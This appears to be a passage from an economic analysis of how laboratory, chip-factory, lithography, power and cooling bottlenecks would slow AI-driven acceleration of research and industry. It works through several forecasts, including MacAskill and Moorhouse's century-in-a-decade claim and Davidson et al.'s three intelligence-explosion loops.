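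Jones and Tonetti's model is also a poor guide to probability, because they simulate three futures without saying which is most likely. In the first, 3% of tasks stay human for ever; in the second, the human share shrinks towards zero; and in the third, machines eventually do everything. In their January version, income follows almost the same path in all three for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from ordinary growth figures which future was coming.

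The most useful evidence on whether the historical pattern will continue would be the share of remaining human work that machines take over each year in mining, machine building, construction and repair. Researchers could measure this from records of hours worked instead of asking a chatbot. If the share rose from about 2% a year to 10% or more and stayed there, the historical pattern would no longer be a good basis for forecasts.

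Wages would help identify the bottlenecks. If tasks that still needed people were holding up production, the pay of electricians and machine repairers should rise quickly as robots spread. If their pay fell while factories kept expanding, machines would probably be taking over those tasks too. Companies order machine tools and power equipment long before a factory opens, so these orders would be an early sign of whether investors expected enough buyers.

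Evidence about restraint would have to come from places that limit automated factories or data centres while their neighbours do not. Binder's argument would gain support if investment moved across the border and the restricting government then relaxed its limits. If governments instead kept their limits for many years after seeing their neighbours grow richer, that would count against it.

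## What the delays mean for research and computing

AI may be able to do most of the thinking in research years before robots can build laboratories and chip factories. Researchers would then have more ideas than they could test. The more physical work their research requires, the less AI would speed it up during those years.

### A four-year project

Suppose a project needs two years of thinking, one year of experiments and one year of building equipment, one after the other. If AI does the thinking a hundred times faster, that part takes about a week and the whole project takes about two years. Speeding up the thinking further could save at most that week. If robots also build the equipment twice as fast, the project takes about 1.5 years.

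| | Thinking | Experiments | Building | Total | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year | 4.0 years | 1× |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 1 week | 1 year | 1 year | 2.0 years | 2.0× |
| Building also twice as fast | 1 week | 1 year | 6 months | 1.5 years | 2.6× |
| Experiments also four times faster | 1 week | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 5.2× |

In the first three rows, the experiments always take a year, but researchers could often shorten that. Suppose there are twelve experiments that take a month each. If each one depends on the result of the one before, extra equipment doesn't help. If they can be run in four rounds of three, a laboratory with three sets of equipment could finish in four months, but someone would first have to build the two extra sets.

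Simulation could replace some experiments, especially where earlier measurements are good enough to check its results. AI could also choose better experiments. For example, one test with eight possible results can distinguish between eight explanations, which would take three yes-or-no tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if laboratories became the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to planning the most useful experiments.

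The example also leaves out competition for laboratories, which could make the gain smaller. Suppose a field has ten laboratories and each project occupies one for a year. If researchers already do their thinking while other teams use the equipment, the field completes ten projects a year however fast they think. Faster thinking shortens each project, but the field speeds up only if AI picks better projects or needs fewer experiments for each.

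### Robots in the laboratory

Robots can increase the number of experiments much more than they can shorten each one. Suppose a biology experiment takes four hours of handling and then 20 hours for the cells to grow. A technician on an eight-hour shift can set up two a day. A robot that does the handling in one hour could set up 24 a day, if there were enough incubators. But each experiment would take 21 hours instead of 24, so a series in which each experiment depends on the one before would take only an eighth less time.

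Leading chip factories are already fully automated except for maintenance and repair, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant in the United States. Even so, the most advanced plants have usually taken one to two years to reach a good yield. If each batch takes three months, that is enough time for only four to eight successive rounds of corrections.

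The engineer doubts that simulation could replace these test batches. A change in step 50 of the process may cause a defect in step 350, and some defects appear only when a plant is processing 1,000 silicon wafers a day. So the delay remains, even though the industry has spent heavily on automating wafer handling.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade, and that rapid industrial growth would follow. In their basic model, that much progress requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work and discoveries get harder to make. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. Even in their cautious projection, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the ten years after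 it matches human effort.

The allowance for equipment is enough only if extra thinking can largely make up for a shortage of laboratories. One of their formulas makes the initial pace of progress proportional to

(C^0.7 × P^0.3)^0.75,

where C is the amount of thinking and P is the amount of physical labour and equipment, both relative to today. With the same laboratories, 80 times as much thinking makes progress ten times as fast. The formula has no upper limit, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment.

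The weak-link formula from the previous section, with σ = 0.5, gives lower estimates. It replaces the part in brackets with 1/(0.7/C + 0.3/P). The table compares the pace of progress under the two assumptions.

| Thinking | Laboratories | Pace if thinking can make up for equipment | Pace with weak links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80× | same as today | 10× | 2.4× |
| 80× | 10× | 17× | 11× |
| 1,000,000× | same as today | 1,400× | 2.5× |
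| 1,000,000× | 10× | 2,400× | 14× |

If research has weak links, a century's worth of progress would take about 40 years with today's laboratories, even with a million times as much thinking. Ten times as many laboratories could cut that to less than ten years. Nobody has measured which formula better describes research on this scale.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a scenario in which additional researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if discoveries do not get harder to make. They acknowledge that, on that assumption, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

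### Which fields could speed up first

Their better argument is that the slowest fields do not set the overall pace. Mathematics, theoretical economics and much of computer science need little equipment besides computers. Computational biology can use data that laboratories have already collected. Progress in these fields could be very fast even if particle physicists had to wait for a new accelerator and drug developers for patients in a trial.

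In many fields, such as materials science, robotics and synthetic biology, researchers can simulate some experiments but have to check the results physically. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed about 80 years to do what AlphaFold did in one year. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that people had spent decades measuring, and it does not fully explain how proteins fold or predict all their biological properties. In an unfamiliar field, AI would have less data to learn from.

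Averaging research progress across fields can also obscure what matters for industry, because some of the research that would speed up industry most is in fields that depend on equipment. A century's worth of progress in mathematics would not by itself produce a durable robot hand, because engineers have to run the hand for months to find out when it breaks.

Even so, research would plausibly speed up before industry does, because it uses a small part of the economy. Suppose laboratories and their equipment make up 2% of a country's capital. Expanding them tenfold would require new capital equal to 18% of the total, whereas doubling industry would require far more. Governments and companies could give laboratories priority, and people directed by AI could run the extra experiments until robots were ready. Specialised instruments would probably run short first, as machine tools did in the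 Second World War.

AI research might speed up first, because its experiments run on computers. The supply of chips would partly determine how long that could continue.

### Three loops that improve AI

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops. In the first, AI designs better AI software. In the second, AI designs better chips, which run more capable AI. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories, whose chips run more AI. The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better software, so halving the number of calculations a program needs counts as doubling effective compute.

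| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress in this loop alone keeps accelerating | Possible increase in effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

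Only the third loop, making ever more chips, needs a growing physical workforce, because it requires more factories, and those require more builders, machines, mines and power stations. Better software can run on existing chips, and the same number of factories can make better chips, although technicians still have to test them and install new equipment.

The boundary between the second and third loops is less clear than the table suggests. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but companies then need about a year to make as many chips as they already have. Better lithography machines take longer because they often need new factories. Davidson and his colleagues agreed when a reader pointed this out.

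The chances in the table depend on how much harder each improvement is than the last. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the research input produces 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If AI does all the research and its effort grows in proportion to its output, then at 1.2 each doubling of output takes about 11% less time than the one before. At 0.4, each takes almost three times as long, and progress soon becomes very slow. They give software only an even chance because the range includes both outcomes.

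The third loop has the highest chance of accelerating progress because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, unless resources run short. With all three loops together, the chance rises to 90%. These estimates do not account for regulation or conflict.

If software progress slowed early, the physical delays would matter much more. In one scenario that the three consider fairly plausible, better software and chip design are not enough to speed up AI progress, which stays at about the pace of 2020–2024 until chip production grows quickly. In another, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and further progress depends on better chips and more factories. In both, the most capable AI would arrive only after a long industrial build-up.

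### Building and equipping a chip factory

An advanced chip factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. It needs almost dust-free air, and most of the cost is for its hundreds or thousands of specialised machines. Reaching a good yield then takes another one to two years. Unless some of the work overlaps, the factory runs well only three to six years after construction starts.

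Most chip factories are also getting more expensive. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) describes Rock's law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, typically spends 30–50% of its revenue on factories and equipment. Without outside money, it could invest only two to three times as much, even if it spent all its revenue this way. An industry that invested a small share of its revenue could increase its spending by a much larger factor.

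The most advanced factories also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tonnes, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation. The Samsung engineer gives ASML's output as about 65 machines per quarter in some places and per year in others. The yearly figure must be right, because other recent estimates are similar.

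*Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, puts ASML's output at about 70 machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030. ASML would then have made about 700 in total. If output rises steadily from 70 in 2026, about half of the 700 would be made in the four years to 2030, so the total would double in roughly four years. Doubling it again in a single year would take another 700 machines, seven times the expected output for 2030.

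The Samsung engineer expects AI to speed up the growth of chip capacity only a little. The industry association SEMI forecasts that capacity for advanced chips will grow by about 14% a year. The engineer thinks AI that does all office work at ten times human speed, even with capable humanoid robots, would raise this to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two to three years. At those rates, capacity would double in 4.1 to 4.5 years instead of 5.3.

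The engineer calls this estimate a guess and wrote the post with heavy help from an AI model. The reasons for expecting little change within three years are still good, since any factory that opens in that time is probably already under construction, but they are weaker for later years. The post argues that robots would add little because chip factories already need few people. However, robots could also build more factories for ASML and its suppliers.

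Lee doubts that a chip factory would run much faster without its staff. Cotra replies that the main gain would come from building more factories, because TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that they are hard to build mainly because few people have the expertise.

The engineer would accept that the obstacles are mostly organisational if AI helped ASML raise production from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Production would then be doubling about every 15 months, close to the pace Binder calculates for a whole automated economy.

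### Could chips hold back physical growth?

The first reader to raise this under Binder's original post had expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. The reader still thought rapid growth was likely but wanted a closer analysis. Binder replied, as already described, that chips are a small part of the capital and that companies can start earlier on factories that take a long time to build.

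The reader was not convinced, because chip making is very complex and nobody knows whether a large increase in spending could expand it so quickly. Chips might not limit the first doubling but could limit the fourth. Binder acknowledged he had not studied the question in detail.

Binder's answer addresses the cost of chips, but a cheap part can still delay production, as reducers do for humanoids. A better test is to count the lithography machines needed to make the robots' chips. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a server that draws about 12 kilowatts does as many calculations as 30 human brains. At one brain's worth of computing per robot, ten million robots would need about 330,000 servers, which draw 4 gigawatts. According to the notes on Patel's interview, 3.5 lithography machines can make enough AI chips for 1 gigawatt, presumably in a year.

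| Robots | Power of their AI chips | Lithography machines, working for one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 4 GW | 14 |
| 100 million | 40 GW | 140 |
| 1 billion | 400 GW | 1,400 |

On these figures, advanced chips would not limit the first ten million robots. The 700 machines of 2030 could make enough chips for a billion robots in two years if they made nothing else. But AI doing office work and research would also need many of those chips. And if a robot needed a hundred times as much computing as a brain, ten million robots would need a year's output from 1,400 machines. The dispute therefore depends mainly on how much computing AI needs to control a robot.

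Another reader suggested that older types of chip might be enough. EUV machines are hard to produce quickly, but chips with larger features do not need them. Over 90% of the world's chip-making capacity makes chips with features of 7 nanometres or more, according to The Economist's *AI has returned chipmaking to the heart of computer technology* (2025). These chips already control cars and machine tools, and they could run most of a robot's motors and sensors.

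Running the robots' AI on older chips would use more electricity. At 12 kilowatts for 30 robots, each robot's computing takes about 400 watts. If older chips used five times as much power for the same work, this would rise to 2 kilowatts, twice what Binder allows for the robot's body. That would be expensive but possible.

Older chips are easier to make than the most advanced ones, but they can also run short. A shortage in 2021 disrupted the production of cars and electronics. Factories for older chips could probably expand faster than factories for the most advanced chips, but they would still have to expand as fast as robot production.

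### The shortages of 2026

The AI boom has partly tested how the chip industry responds to rapidly growing demand. *Battle for the AI Data Center*, from the investment newsletter Fireside Alpha, reports the analyst Stacy Rasgon's view that AI chips ran short first, followed by memory, chip-making machines, networking equipment, power electronics and finally ordinary processors. He says memory prices are roughly doubling every quarter, which would raise them about 16-fold if it continued for a year.

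Patel also expects the shortage to keep moving from one input to another. According to the notes on his interview, packaging for AI chips was the limit in 2023, power and data centres in 2024 and 2025, and advanced processors and memory from 2026. Memory now takes 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending. He expects lithography machines to become the limit between 2028 and 2030.

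Many projects still have trouble getting power. TechSoda's *The Semiconductor Supercycle* cites LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman as saying that buyers wait 24 to 30 months for large transformers, which need a special electrical steel and skilled workers to wind them. It adds that more than two-thirds of planned AI infrastructure in the United States is dormant because it cannot connect to the grid. That share may include projects that developers would not have finished anyway.

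Patel thinks companies can get around the power shortage more easily than the lithography shortage. According to Longport, an investment site, he cites converted aircraft engines and fuel cells, which can power a data centre without a grid connection. Cooling is another constraint. Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence* says liquid cooling technology exists, but installing complete, reliable systems across thousands of racks is difficult.

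These reports come mostly from investment analysts, who have an interest in identifying the next scarce product, but they fit the pattern Binder's critics expect, in which a small part of the supply chain delays much larger investments. They also show companies finding ways around some shortages within a year or two. Companies would have less time to do this in an economy that doubled every year, because each shortage would have to end before the next doubling.

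### How new factories would improve AI

More chips and power stations would in turn speed up AI research. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing power of the largest training runs has recently grown 4.2-fold a year, and software efficiency threefold. Together, these double effective compute every 3.3 months.

Companies have achieved this partly by spending more, buying better chips and using a larger share of the world's chip production for AI. They cannot keep increasing that share forever. If physical computing power stopped growing and software kept improving at its current pace, effective compute would double every 7.6 months. If physical computing power instead doubled every year because robots were building chip factories, effective compute would double every 4.6 months. The true difference is probably larger, since researchers also need chips to test new software.

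By the three authors' measure, each advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, has required about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Another such increase would take 6.3 years without more physical computing and 3.8 years if physical computing doubled annually. New factories could therefore bring later advances forward by years, but they would do little in the first few years, during construction.

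The location of AI progress might also change. If software alone drives progress, the United States has the advantage because it has most of the advanced chips. Once progress depends on new factories, countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, could play a larger part.

Power would probably become less of a constraint as industry grew. The 700 lithography machines expected by 2030 could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year, and each year's chips would use about two-fifths as much electricity as the United States does now. If electricity generation doubled in about four years, as Binder estimates for the early build-up, the extra power could run more than two years' worth of those chips, but only if other industries did not need it first.
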